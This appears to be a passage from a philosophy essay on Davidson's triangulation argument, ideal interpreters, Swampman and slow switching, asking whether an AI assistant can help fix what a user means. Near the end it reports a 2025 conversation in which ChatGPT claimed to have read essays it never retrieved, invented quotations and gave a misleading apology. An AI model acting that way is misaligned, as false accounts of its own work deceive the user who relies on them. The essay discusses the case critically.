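Even a reader who sides with Verheggen so far may not have to accept that thought requires an actual second person. Ludwig points out that the argument from error requires a creature to have correctly *applied* the concept of error in a conversation that really took place. But we usually treat having a concept as an ability. We judge whether someone has the concept of a triangle by what she can do, however she came to be able to do it. If the ability is enough, a creature might only need to be capable of conversation, even if it has never had one. Ludwig also asks whether the application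 has to be correct or need only seem correct to the creature. A brain in a vat with experiences just like ours would seem to have as much use for the concept of an object as we do. On these weaker readings, Davidson would still have shown that thought requires language, but a merely possible second person could be enough.

### Two people in front of a television

The argument from content relies on the idea that the chains of causes leading to two creatures' responses meet at one thing, not on anyone noticing a mistake.

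Ludwig imagines two people who exclaim at the same moment while watching the news. The causes of their exclamations meet at the screen. But the signal that lit up the screen, the studio that sent it, and the event the studio was relaying, say a flood, also caused both exclamations. The viewers are presumably thinking about the flood, but the point where the causes meet gives us no reason to pick the flood over the studio.

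Davidson's appeal to the *nearest* shared cause gives the wrong answer when two people watch television. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* points out that their nearest shared cause is the light in front of the screen, which neither of them is thinking about. Repetition doesn't help either, because even if they watch every evening, the signal and the studio are causes each time, as well as the screen.

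Televisions make this easy to see because people built the causal chain, but the same is true in every case. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can have influenced an exclamation only if light from the event could have reached the speaker in time. The region containing all such events is called the speaker's past light cone. Light crosses the metre between two people on a sofa in about three billionths of a second, so their past light cones overlap almost completely. To trace a causal chain, we follow one line back through a light cone and treat everything else in it as background. We can draw many such lines, so two people never share just one cause.

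Even if we picked one link in the chain, we would still have to say what kind of thing it is. If cows usually cause a certain response, so do things that are either cows or horses seen in fog. That category seems odd to us, but we can't assume that a creature shares our categories if we are trying to construct its categories from causes and responses alone. The responses raise the same problem, since two exclamations can be alike in being loud, being short or coming from people who are sitting down.

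Davidson relied on the similarities that come naturally to *us*. Ludwig thinks we do interpret people this way, but that Davidson isn't entitled to rely on it. The argument was meant to start from facts that can be stated without mentioning anyone's mind, and what strikes us as similar is a fact about our own psychology. Also, not all possible thinkers would find the same things similar. Some animals live mainly by smell or hearing, and a creature that could detect magnetic fields might group things in ways that would never occur to us.

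Perhaps Davidson should accept that it is indeterminate what the viewers are thinking about, since he accepted some indeterminacy in all interpretation. But then we could say the same about a solitary creature. It would have thoughts with very indeterminate content, and it would not need a second creature in order to think.

Briscoe points out that we can also choose between near and distant causes by looking at why a creature responds as it does. On the philosopher Ruth Millikan's view, the explanation is the creature's evolutionary history. Its ancestors presumably survived because they hid when a lion was near, not because they hid when their nerve endings fired in a particular pattern, so the response is about lions. Although this doesn't obviously tell us whether the creature responds to lions as lions or simply as danger, it does seem to pick out the distant cause over the near one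 without a second creature.

### Do speakers pick out the flood themselves?

Verheggen thinks the television case rests on a misunderstanding. Ludwig looks at the two viewers from outside and asks whether their behaviour shows what they have in mind. Verheggen replies that no observer could tell in this way. In her view, the speakers themselves help to determine which causes count, so we can explain what they have in mind only "from within".

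This is a good answer for ordinary viewers. The many shared causes don't confuse them, because they can ask each other which one they mean. If one says "How awful" and the other says "Yes, it's gone completely green", the first can reply that she meant the flood. They can also turn the television off and agree that the flood is still going on.

But they manage this by already having thoughts about floods and screens, and Ludwig asked how adding a second person could help to produce such thoughts. He presses the point with a story in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*. By a freak accident, some sand, sea water and coconuts on a desert island form an exact physical duplicate of a living person. The duplicate, Robin, acts and sounds just as the original would in her place, but she has never met anyone. On another island, the same accident produces a second Robin and Friday, a duplicate of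 the original person's best friend. These two meet one day and later disagree about whether they have visited a certain blackberry bush before.

Suppose a bizarre interpretation fits everything the solitary Robin does as well as the obvious one, so her behaviour doesn't settle what she thinks. Then there should be a matching bizarre interpretation of Friday, and the two should still fit together after he and the second Robin meet. If so, their meeting hasn't ruled out the bizarre interpretations.

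Verheggen has two replies. First, she thinks it begs the question to describe the solitary Robin as producing what we would readily take for English, when we have no idea what could have given her a language. Second, she says we could not interpret the pair by watching them either, because we would have to talk with them to find out which aspects of things they respond to. She concedes a good deal with the second reply, because if we learn no more from watching the pair than from watching the solitary Robin, the difference between them must lie in something other than the behaviour an observer could record. She thinks the difference is that two speakers can settle a dispute objectively and a solitary person can't.

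So her answer to the television case depends on her claim about who alone gets to decide. Her answer is circular, but that is acceptable because she offers only a necessary condition for thought. She still has to show that thought is impossible without that condition, and she hasn't shown that a solitary person who was granted thoughts could not be wrong by their own standards. Until she does, her account describes how speakers single out a flood but doesn't show that only speakers could.

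Davidson's argument also assumes that something must explain what gives a thought its content. Ludwig calls this assumption "[Determination]" and objects that Davidson's support for it is circular. Davidson argued that meaning must be public because language is, and that the same holds for thought because thought requires language. But the triangulation argument was supposed to establish that thought requires language. Thoughts might instead simply have content that nothing more basic explains. Verheggen replies, following the philosopher Crispin Wright, that we shouldn't give up on explanations too soon. That is a good reason to look for an explanation, but not to believe that triangulation is the right one.

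### Could joint attention do the work?

In *Joint attention, triangulation and radical interpretation*, Ingar Brinck (2004) offers an explanation of why it is so hard to get meaning out of triangulation. If triangulation involves only causes and responses, it can't establish what either person is responding to, but if it involves beliefs about the other person's beliefs, it can't explain how interpretation starts. For example, someone who waves a hand may be greeting a friend or cooling herself. An interpreter has to know what she is responding to before he can tell which of her movements belong together.

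Brinck's proposal is that joint attention lies between these two. In joint attention, two people look at the same thing as a result of attending to each other. Suppose a woman has seen someone hide a valuable object in one of several identical boxes, and she wants to show her companion which one. No box stands out, so he can't just look at whatever catches his eye. He has to notice that she is interested in one of them and treat this as a reason to follow her gaze. Three things must happen:

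- Each attends to the other's attention, and understands that it is directed at something.
- They make what Brinck calls attention contact, usually by meeting each other's eyes, so that each is attending to the other's attention.
- They look back and forth between each other and the box.

A woman looks at a box and intends a man to look at it because he has seen her do so. According to Brinck, neither needs to think about the other's beliefs or intentions, because each can see what they need to know from where the other is looking.

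Briscoe would disagree, at least about conversation. He uses Christopher Peacocke's account, on which full joint attention requires each person to be aware that both are attending and to be aware of this shared awareness. He concludes that joint attention of this kind presupposes thought and so can't be what makes thought possible. He and Brinck are partly discussing different things, since Brinck deliberately describes a simpler process. But that process also does less to determine what someone is thinking about. Following the woman's gaze leads her companion to the box but doesn't single out its colour or its lid. Two television viewers who follow each other's gaze will both look at the screen, whether they are thinking about the screen or the flood.

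Brinck accepts that joint attention only makes language possible, and that people still need to talk to settle which aspect of a thing they mean. She also allows that a person's thoughts can have content when nobody has interpreted them. Perception sorts things into categories that suit the individual, and small children can tell objects apart before they can name them. On her view, a second person is needed only for content that two people can share in a language. Her view is plausible, but accepting it means giving up Davidson's conclusion that a creature that has never communicated can't think at all.

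O'Madagain tries to rescue more of that conclusion by extending joint attention from boxes to claims. He takes from the philosopher Edmund Husserl the idea that to see something as independent of me, I must recognise that there are actual points of view on it that I don't have. For a claim such as "it's raining", this means recognising that someone else has a different attitude to it. Nobody can see or point at a claim, so two people can attend to one together only by talking. For example, Sally says she believes it's raining, and Anne says she doesn't.

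Some evidence about children fits this. Children generally learn sentences like "Sally believes that..." before they can say that a sponge that looks like a rock is really a sponge, or that another child will be wrong about where her toy is after someone has moved it. Deaf children whose parents don't sign develop these abilities later, which suggests that learning such sentences helps to cause them.

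However, evidence of a delay doesn't show impossibility, and this evidence concerns how human children typically develop, whereas Davidson's claim was about any possible thinker. The tests could even count against him, because most three-year-olds fail them. If that means they lack the idea of a false belief, and if belief requires that idea, then talkative three-year-olds have no beliefs. The person on the hillside also remains a problem for him. Her belief that she was looking at a man was an actual attitude to a claim, and she no longer has it. It isn't clear why remembering that belief couldn't do for her what Anne does for Sally.

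### How much dependence on others would it prove?

On balance, Davidson has not shown that a second person is necessary for thought, though one may be. Anyone who wants to argue that an AI can help to fix a person's intentions therefore needs a different reason to accept the first premise, that interaction with an interpreter and a shared world fixes content.

A natural replacement is interpretationism, which requires only that someone *could* interpret a person correctly. Briscoe attributes a view of this kind to Daniel Dennett, who held that the patterns in people's behaviour are real whether or not anyone notices them. Ludwig thinks Davidson could adopt something similar and give up very little, since he could still say that a thinker must be *able* to speak and to interpret others. But the change would seriously weaken the argument about AI, because the mere possibility of an interpreter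 gives Nadia's assistant no part in fixing what she intends.

Another replacement is Tyler Burge's social externalism, which says that what some of a person's words and thoughts are about depends on how the people around her use those words. A patient who says "arthritis" may be talking about what doctors call arthritis, even if she doesn't know how they define it. As Briscoe explains, this view neither implies nor follows from the claim that thought requires communication. It could give other people a role in fixing particular thoughts, but the role would belong to a whole community of speakers. Davidson also rejected social externalism. Verheggen reports that he thought only the speaker's own attitudes can contribute to what she means.

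Suppose instead that the triangulation argument succeeds. Verheggen is careful about how much it would then prove:

- A speaker must have fixed the meaning of *some* of her words with other people. She can mean table by "table" without ever having discussed a table with anyone.
- The other people can't do it for her. Verheggen once considered whether a partner who had the idea of error could fix the meanings of someone who lacked it, and she rejected this, because such a person would be no different from an automaton.
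- Once a word has a meaning, the speaker's judgements about what she means by it are answerable to that meaning and don't create it afresh each time.
- The speaker has to go on caring how she uses a word. If she no longer wants to use "sunny" for sunny weather, it stops meaning that for her, but a companion doesn't have to stay around to keep the meaning in place.

This is a strong claim about where thought comes from, but it implies little about any particular conversation. Nadia talked with people for decades before she used an AI system, so she met the condition long ago. If the argument works, she could not have intended anything about a reading room without a history like that. The argument doesn't show that her current interlocutor helps to determine whether "local" includes a student who commutes. It does allow for this, since particular words can get their meanings from particular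 exchanges, and adults still have such exchanges.

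## Must the interpreter exist, and must the interpreting go on?

The second premise of the argument about AI is that current interpreters count as well as past ones. Davidson's readers have found several claims in his work about how a person's thoughts depend on an interpreter:

1. **Interpretability:** someone could work out what she thinks.
2. **Ideal interpreter:** she thinks whatever an imagined interpreter with all the relevant evidence would say she thinks.
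3. **History:** she must at some time have triangulated with real people.
4. **Continuing interpretation:** those she talks with now go on helping to fix what she thinks.

Suppose Nadia took a job in a lighthouse and spoke to nobody all winter. Someone could still interpret her, an ideal interpreter would still reach a verdict about what she thinks, and her past interactions with other people would be unchanged. She would lack only continuing interpretation. If her thoughts needed that, they would start to lose their content over the winter, which is very hard to believe.

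A sensible version of the fourth claim is therefore weaker, namely that when Nadia has someone to talk to, they may help to fix some of what she thinks. This is enough for the argument about AI, and it is the only one of the four that straightforwardly gives her assistant a role.

### What the imagined interpreter is for

According to Verheggen, Kathrin Glüer regards the radical interpreter as a mere "dramatic device" that we can dismiss once the thought experiment is over. On this reading, we imagine the interpreter to see which facts give words their meaning, such as what causes a speaker to hold a sentence true. Those facts are there whether or not anyone investigates them. Similarly, we might explain solubility by describing someone who drops salt in water, but salt is soluble even if no one ever does so.

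An imagined interpreter might still limit which facts matter. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* (2022) attributes such a view to Glüer's later account of Davidson. On this view, people communicate what they mean, so the evidence for it must be available to an ordinary interpreter, who doesn't know everything.

The paper rejects this limit. It describes imaginary creatures as much like us as possible, except that they see ultraviolet colours as bees do. We would be wrong to deny that they have beliefs about those colours just because we can't see them. We would need to know some optics to interpret these creatures, and once such theoretical knowledge is allowed, there is no principled place to stop, according to the paper. A scan of Nadia's brain could then count as evidence of what she intended, but her assistant would still not help make it true that she intended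 it.

The interpreter's purposes may matter. The paper finds this idea in Dennett, who held that attributing beliefs and desires to others is useful to people with particular interests. The philosopher Robert Williams objected that, as an account of what beliefs are, this would make each person's beliefs relative to someone else's perspective. That perspective would itself consist partly of beliefs, so the account would also be circular.

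*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* accepts a kind of circularity but tries to avoid the relativity. Lions and people care about different things, and the correct interpretation of a lion has to take into account what the lion cares about. This is a problem for the view that the assistant's own leanings could settle what Nadia meant by "local". Two assistants with different leanings might interpret her differently, but their leanings wouldn't make either interpretation correct.

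Following John Hawthorne, the paper allows the interpreter only one interest, an interest in truth. Anyone who wants to know whether it is raining also has an interest in whether it is true that it is raining, so all agents have this interest. But because every interpreter shares it, it can't explain why Nadia would intend one thing with one assistant and something else with another. The paper adds that nothing in its argument requires the interpreter to interact with the person.

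### Byrne's ideal interpreter

Alex Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, gives the second claim an exact form. He attributes it to both Davidson and Dennett, with some caution, and states it for belief:

*A person believes that p if and only if an ideal interpreter with the right information, supposing there were one, would attribute to that person the belief that p.*

Byrne uses "interpretivism" for the view that we can know this a priori, by reasoning alone. The interpreter is an idealised human being. She can't start out knowing what the person believes, because that would make the claim trivial.

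This formula does not require the interpreter to exist. Byrne also denies that it explains what makes something a belief that p. The "if and only if" runs in both directions, with no obvious reason to treat either side as more basic. The formula presupposes that there are facts about content, since the interpreter's own judgements are beliefs.

Dennett and Davidson imagine different interpreters. Dennett's is what Byrne calls the Homely Interpreter, who uses the same methods we use on our neighbours but never misapplies them. She might watch the person through hidden cameras. Davidson's Radical Interpreter works from sparser data, such as a record that someone uttered "es regnet" when it was raining. Byrne assumes for the sake of argument that the Radical Interpreter could work from a laboratory without meeting the speaker.

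If two acceptable interpreters would disagree about whether someone has a belief, Byrne treats the case as indeterminate, and the ideal interpreter should report this rather than pick a side. If we extend this to intentions, the ideal interpreter would report that when Nadia gave her instruction, it was indeterminate whether she intended to let the commuting students in. The assistant's draft rules went further than such a report.

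Byrne thinks interpretivism is false. One of his counterexamples is a man with extraordinary powers of perception who believes, on overwhelming evidence, that nobody is observing him. If a Homely Interpreter began to observe him, however discreetly, he would notice and stop believing this, so she could never discover that belief. We could restrict the formula to what people believe while an interpreter is present, but then it wouldn't apply to people without one.

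Another objection is what Byrne calls the problem of actuality. Someone walking through a forest, thinking about philosophy, glimpses a rabbit, thinks "a rabbit", gives no sign of having seen it, and soon forgets it. She believed that a rabbit was there, and if she had met a hunter a moment later, she would have told him. But she moved exactly as she would have if she had missed the rabbit. To discover her belief, the interpreter must know what she *would* have done as well as what she did. Byrne points out that this would take an enormous amount of such knowledge, which no neighbour or anthropologist has.

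This objection is strong against the idea that an idealised version of one of us could discover everything a person believes. It is weaker against someone who stipulates that the interpreter knows all the person's dispositions, as the description of Nadia's case in effect did. But such an interpreter would be much less like a real one, and Byrne thinks that arguments for interpretivism based on ordinary interpretation would then no longer support it.

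He also doubts that an interpreter could always learn a person's language by observation, because the person might hardly ever talk. Davidson may not have disagreed, since in a 1994 reply that Byrne cites, he denied having argued that *every* language is open to radical interpretation. That makes even the claim of interpretability less secure than it first seems.

Byrne especially criticizes Davidson's 1992 suggestion that nobody could meet all the conditions for being interpretable without actually being interpreted. Byrne takes this to imply that if nobody had ever overheard him say "chair", there would be no fact about what he used the word to refer to. Davidson could reply that a listener *would* have taken Byrne to mean chairs. But that reply relies on a merely possible listener, which Davidson's argument was supposed to show isn't enough.

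### A history with other people

Davidson can avoid this result if he requires only that speakers have the right kind of history. In a passage Verheggen quotes, he says that a person's causal history must trace back "directly or indirectly, to triangular experiences". Byrne's "chair" could then refer to chairs because of what he had learned from other people, even if he said the word only when he was alone. Nadia would also still have her thoughts while she was in the lighthouse.

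Verheggen thinks Davidson always required actual interaction, while Glüer reads him as first requiring only interpretability and later changing his mind. Verheggen points out that Davidson never acknowledged such a change and that he described radical interpretation as an instance of triangulation. Since she also holds that an interpreter has to talk with a speaker and not just watch, she infers that the speaker must have triangulated with others to have a language.

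This inference is open to question. A doctor may have to question a patient to find out where it hurts, but the pain doesn't depend on the conversation. Verheggen answers that reflecting on radical interpretation shows how meanings come about as well as how we discover them. But Glüer could agree that it shows which facts determine meaning and still deny that those facts include the existence of an actual interpreter.

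Davidson's best-known case for requiring a history is Swampman, from *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. The replica walks home, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

Davidson nevertheless denied that Swampman would mean anything by his words or have any thoughts. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. He makes the sound "house", but he didn't learn it in circumstances that would give it a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he lacks the history that would connect him to other people and the world in the right way.

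Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig pointed out that Davidson's claim that Swampman means nothing conflicts with his account of radical interpretation. An interpreter who observed Swampman would find that he said "house" when houses were around, and could build as good a theory of his language as of Davidson's own. If what such an interpreter could learn is all there is to know about a speaker's meaning, Swampman means what Davidson meant. Verheggen agrees that Swampman is clearly interpretable.

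One could remove the conflict by including the speaker's history in what the interpreter must know. She would discover that Swampman had none and withdraw her interpretation. But then an interpreter who knew all of a speaker's dispositions to respond to the world could still be completely wrong about whether he meant anything, which Davidson's early account gave no reason to expect.

Another possibility comes from a footnote in which Davidson says that Swampman could think eventually but "simply needs time" to acquire a suitable history. If Verheggen is right that interpreters have to talk with a speaker, then an interpreter who worked with Swampman for long enough would help give him the history he lacked, and her theory might be true by the time she finished it. This reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because Swampman would say "house" the same way on his first day and a year later,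 yet the word would mean something only later.

Swampman is too strange an example to support much of the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Davidson regretted using it, and he said at the time that his arguments required no science fiction. But the footnote helps clarify the history requirement. Swampman could acquire all his thoughts from the people he meets after the lightning strikes, so the relevant history doesn't have to end with childhood. Davidson also wrote that the meanings of our words depend partly on the circumstances in which we learned *and used* them.

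Nadia's conversations with her assistant last month could therefore belong to the history that gives her words their meaning, even though they are recent. Whether they do depends on whether an AI is a suitable partner and on how those conversations affected her words.

### Slow switching

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain XYZ, a liquid with a different chemical structure from water. XYZ looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water". Putnam argued that the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, even for people who know no chemistry.

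In 1988 Tyler Burge considered what would happen if someone named Oscar moved between two such planets without knowing it. When Oscar arrives on Twin Earth, he is still thinking about H₂O, so he is mistaken when he points to a glass of XYZ and calls it water. But after he has lived there long enough, it seems his word "water" will refer to XYZ, without his having noticed any change. Philosophers call this slow switching, and have mostly discussed whether people in Oscar's position can know what they are thinking. The case also suggests that where an adult now lives can change the content of her thoughts.

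It is less clear what changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* sets out several possibilities. Oscar's old concept might disappear, or he might keep it and gain a second one. The new concept might cover both liquids, or it might be indeterminate which concept he is using.

Suppose that, after years on Twin Earth, Oscar says, "Water is all I drink now, but I used to drink water with gin." He is now drinking XYZ, so his first use of "water" seems to refer to XYZ. If he means the same thing both times, he is wrong about his past, because the drinks he remembers contained H₂O. But Jane Heal pointed out that we could equally start with the memory. His second use of "water" would then refer to H₂O, and if he means the same thing both times, he is wrong about what he drinks now.

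Heal also asked when a switch is complete. In his first few days on Twin Earth, Oscar might explain "water" by mentioning what he bathed in last week, what he skated on last winter and what is in the glass in front of him. The first two are H₂O and the third is XYZ. On Heal's account, people use words like "water" by comparing new samples with ones they remember and can recognise again. The switch is complete when samples from the new environment have replaced the old ones in these comparisons.

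Sanford Goldberg suggested that we should normally interpret Oscar by reference to where he lives now. Exceptions include cases where he has just arrived or means to describe a particular event on Earth. In the second case, it would help to know whether he would reject the Twin Earth interpretation if someone told him about the move.

Davidson doubted Putnam's example. Verheggen reports that he saw no reason why a shared chemical structure should *necessarily* be the similarity that determines what "water" refers to. Speakers might care more that a liquid is drinkable and has no smell. If so, "water" could have covered both liquids from the start, and moving Oscar between planets wouldn't have changed what he meant. The meaning of his word would change only if he changed how he sorted things, probably through conversation with the people around him.

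### Does moving from people to an AI change what someone means?

Suppose that Nadia used to discuss the library with colleagues and now discusses it almost entirely with her assistant. Like Oscar's, her words could gradually change in meaning without her noticing. But Oscar's thoughts came to be about a different liquid, while the tables, books and rain around Nadia are the same as before. Her assistant has replaced her colleagues, but her thoughts about tables aren't about either of them.

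On Heal's account, "table" shouldn't switch meaning. Nadia's standard examples of tables are the ones she has seen and used, and she still sees them every day. The same is true of "rain", "door" and most of the words she would use to tell someone to open the library. What she means by these words is already fixed, and should stay fixed unless she begins to sort such things differently.

A better comparison is with someone who moves from England to the United States. At first she uses "pants" for underwear, and some years later for trousers. On Burge's social externalism, the people around her might change what her word means before she realises that they use it differently. Davidson would say that the meaning changes when she begins to intend people to understand her in the new way. On either view, the new speakers can change the meaning only because they use the word differently. If Nadia's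 assistant uses a word just as her colleagues did, there is no new meaning for her word to acquire.

Drift is more likely for words whose standard examples come mainly from conversation. Suppose Nadia used to call someone a "regular" if she saw them in the library most weeks. Her assistant starts to use the word for anyone who borrows at least six books a year. At first she still thinks of familiar faces, but after some months she settles doubtful cases by checking the loan records. A man who reads the newspaper there every morning but never borrows anything no longer counts as a regular. Her word now means something else, and for part of that time its meaning may have been indeterminate.

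Her old notes might then be misleading. If she once wrote that the regulars liked the library to be quiet, she was thinking of the people she saw there. Goldberg's guidelines would support reading the note that way, especially if she would agree once someone reminded her of the man with the newspaper. An assistant that applied her new definition to the old note could get her original meaning wrong.

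It isn't always possible to tell whether someone's meaning has changed or only her beliefs. In Verheggen's example, it may be central to what a speaker means by "rabbit" that rabbits have four legs, but perhaps not that they make a delicious dinner. She says there is no principled way to draw this line, except that speakers are more reluctant to give up the central beliefs. If the assistant tells Nadia that most regulars come on Tuesdays, she has probably only learned something about them. Replacing weekly visits with six loans a year looks more like a change of meaning.

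Even when Nadia's meaning changes, the assistant may only have *caused* the change. She could have found the six-loan rule in a manual and adopted it for the same reasons, and nobody would say that the manual had interpreted her. To claim a larger role for the assistant, we would have to describe a negotiation over the word, like the one about "gavagai". Adults need this kind of negotiation less when they can define a word using other words.

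The second premise is therefore plausible only in a weak form. A current interlocutor can help to fix some of what an adult means, mostly where she has no ready definition and few examples of her own. Slow switching doesn't show that this happens, because the new environment changes Oscar's thoughts without interpreting him.

The case of the commuting students differs from slow switching, which replaces one content with another or adds a second. When Nadia first said "local", her intention had no content about these students to replace. This does not settle whether the assistant did more than prompt her to decide. If she later says she had always meant to include them, she will be reading her present use of "local" back into an instruction that left the matter open.

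## Can an AI be the second person in the triangle?

Davidson wrote about thinking machines in two 1990 essays, *Turing's Test* and *Representation and Interpretation*. He was more open to them than his rejection of Turing's proposal might suggest, but he set conditions. These bear on the third premise of the argument about AI, that an AI can be the kind of interpreter who helps to fix content.

### What typed answers leave out

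In Turing's game, an interrogator types questions to a computer and to a woman and tries to work out which is which. In Davidson's simpler version, the interrogator questions a single object through a terminal and has to decide whether it thinks. Its answers are in good English, fit the questions, and seem to show knowledge of the world. Davidson accepts that this can't be an accident and that thought must be responsible, but the thought may not be the object's own. A programmer could have settled which words go with which things and given the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. The interrogator would be right to find the answers meaningful, but the machine wouldn't mean anything by them.

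Davidson thinks Turing's test reveals too little outward behaviour, though some critics say Turing relied too much on it. We ordinarily know what people mean either because we know they are people, and so learned to talk in the usual way, or because we can watch what prompts their words. The terminal in Turing's test hides both whether the speaker is a person and what prompts its words. Davidson would put the machine in plain view, so that the interrogator could see how its words depend on things that she can see too.

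Even that would not satisfy Davidson, because present behaviour can mislead. He imagines creatures called cogs, which look exactly like dogs but aren't. A man who has met only cogs has learned the word "dog" from them. When he finally meets a dog and says "That's a dog", he says what anyone else would say, but he is mistaken, because his word applies to cogs. Suppose engineers give a computer a sensor and a program that make it output "That's a dog" whenever a dog comes into range. Somebody's knowledge of dogs played a part in the computer's history, but Davidson doubts that this is enough for the computer to mean dog by "dog", since it has had no dealings with dogs itself.

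Davidson finds no reason in principle why an artefact could not think, hope and intend, and he doesn't count its being built by people, or its material, against it. If his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would still regard the friend as a person and would revise his view of what people can be made of. But an artefact would have to resemble a person in important ways, have learned from its own dealings with the world, and be something a human interpreter could understand. He also thinks it best to treat the ability to think as a matter of degree, as it is in a growing child.

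One of Davidson's doubts about the computers of 1990 is harder to defend for present-day language models. A computer could give a traveller the information that Alitalia Flight 19 left Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30, but Davidson denied that it knew this. He thought that having one belief requires having many others, and the computer did not know what a flight was or that Tuesday was a day of the week. A present-day language model can produce many correct sentences about flights, Turin and Tuesdays. Davidson could still say that the model contains this information without knowing any of it, but he would have to base his argument on how its words are connected with the world, because he could no longer point to all the information that the machine was unable to provide.

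### Kuczynski's objection

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, agrees that behaving like a thinker isn't enough to be one, but thinks Davidson's argument fails. He imagines Robo-John, a machine that comes together by chance in a sandstorm and behaves exactly like a man called John. Robo-John can't mean Plato by "Plato", because it has no causal connection to Plato. Kuczynski accepts this, but says it shows only that Robo-John lacks certain concepts, not that it can't think at all.

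Kuczynski supports this with two examples. Someone who dreams about unicorns is thinking, although nothing real corresponds to the images. A brain in a vat could not think about Socrates or water, but he believes it could know what movement is, and what a leg is, since that requires only knowing what legs do. He also believes it could be as good a mathematician as anyone.

The dreamer is weak evidence, because she has had ordinary dealings with the world while awake. The brain in a vat is a better example, but Davidson would deny that it thinks if it had always been in the vat. Kuczynski finds it obvious that an exact duplicate of Einstein's brain would be intelligent, but it's hard to see what could persuade someone who doesn't find it obvious.

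Even if Kuczynski's argument is right, it may not help an AI much with interpreting. To help fix what Nadia means by "this table", an interpreter must be able to think about that table, and general intelligence doesn't guarantee this. The argument is more promising for the word "local". If a machine can grasp what a leg is from what legs do, perhaps it can grasp what a resident is without having met one. The argument therefore helps an AI more when Nadia is talking about roles and rules than when she is talking about the particular people and things around her.

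### What an interpreter has to be able to do

The two lionesses could triangulate on the gazelle without meaning anything, but linguistic triangulation requires more. To see that Nadia is mistaken about a table, her interpreter needs a thought about the table and another about what she believes. If Davidson is right, an AI that means nothing by its words can't do this, however useful its answers are. It could still help her find her mistakes, just as bathroom scales can show her that she was wrong about her weight without disagreeing with her.

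Davidson's essays suggest four conditions for an interpreter:

- **Shared perception:** it perceives things that the person also perceives.
- **Mutual reaction:** it responds to the person's responses, and the person responds to its.
- **History:** it came to use words as it does through dealings with the world and with other speakers.
- **The concept of error:** it can treat the person as possibly wrong, and itself too.

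Suppose Nadia types "The table by the door wobbles" to a chatbot that takes in only text. The table causes her sentence, and her sentence causes the reply. Nadia and the chatbot respond to each other, but only Nadia responds directly to the table. The words on the screen are what they both respond to directly.

Writing can still be a form of contact, and Davidson counts correspondence, along with seeing and talking, as a way of getting to know someone. Two people who had only exchanged letters could discuss a wobbling table. But both would have used tables for years, whereas a model that learned only from text has encountered them only in sentences.

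A conversation from 2025 shows why it is hard to tell whether a chatbot has the concept of error. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, and published screenshots of the conversation. Stone and Stojnić (2026) discuss it in detail in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. ChatGPT praised the essays she linked to. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. It had retrieved none of the essays. When she pressed it, it produced an apology and said it could usually read pieces on one website but had trouble with another. That was also misleading, because it had not read the pieces on either.

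ChatGPT gave explanations of its mistakes that resembled Davidson's "I thought it was an oasis", but they did not describe how the mistakes had come about. This was one conversation with one system, and later systems may do better. Still, it shows that a fluent apology is poor evidence that a system has the concept of error. We would have better evidence if a system opened the essay, checked its quotation against the text and withdrew the quotation, because the correction would depend on the mistake.

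Next, suppose the assistant can see Nadia's screen. If she says "That figure can't be right" about a spreadsheet of loans, the assistant can respond to the same figure. But the borrowers are among the causes of that figure, and so of both responses. The same difficulty arose with the two people watching a flood on television, but they could both go and look at the river. Here only Nadia can check beyond the spreadsheet, by walking into the reading room and finding the borrower.

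A camera would help with this. If Nadia points her phone at the room and asks which table has the loose leg, the system might answer that it's the one by the window. She says no and moves the phone closer, and its next answer depends on what the leg looks like. Each is now responding to the other and to a table they can both see, or at least detect. (Davidson didn't think the details of the sense organs mattered.)

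It is less clear whether the system with the camera has the right history. If engineers trained it on other people's photographs, it resembles the computer with the dog sensor. But a photograph of a dog depends on a dog having been in front of the lens, and many people know squid only from pictures. Davidson required only that a thought about squid trace back to squid somehow, and the system might meet that requirement for dogs and tables. But he also said that an artefact must itself have learned from causal interaction with the world, and photographs that someone else took and sorted are a limited kind of interaction.

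A robot could push the table and find out for itself. If it had carried books around the library for a year, Nadia would also have watched it acquire a history. Davidson thought people could understand an artefact's mind, if it had one, after observing it for long enough. So a robot could share Nadia's surroundings, respond to her and have the right history.

A body alone would not give the robot the concept of error. Davidson described a robot that could learn and defend itself but had no concept of error. Connecting the robot to a language model would give it words for mistakes as well as occasions to make them. Davidson's only test for whether it then had the concept was to try to interpret it as we interpret people and see whether we could make sense of it. A robot that reliably noticed its mistakes, explained them correctly and sometimes pointed out Nadia's would be hard to describe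 without saying that it took itself, or her, to be wrong.

### Do a chatbot's words mean anything?

The dispute over current systems is mostly about text-based models. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) say that some people attribute these models' performance to human-like capacities and others to shallow pattern matching. They trace this split to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

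The sceptics include Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), who argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a speaker's words have meaning only if she has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her listeners naturally took her to mean the other kind.

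They extend this to all words, because any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and something about the speaker has to connect her words to one of them. Sita doesn't need to think about this consciously, as long as her concept of the animal explains why she said "bat".

According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a language model has nothing comparable. Software first splits the text into short pieces called tokens and gives each one a number. The model then works with lists of numbers, called vectors, that stand for the tokens. The word "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket. The model learns to predict which token comes next, and its output is partly random.

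The point about "bat" applies only to the first stage of processing. These models then adjust each token's vector based on the tokens around it, so the two uses of "bat" can end up with quite different vectors. This removes one reason for saying that a model can't have two concepts, though it doesn't prove that it has them. The more serious problem is that a model trained only on text has had no contact with either kind of bat, though this matters less for a system with a camera.

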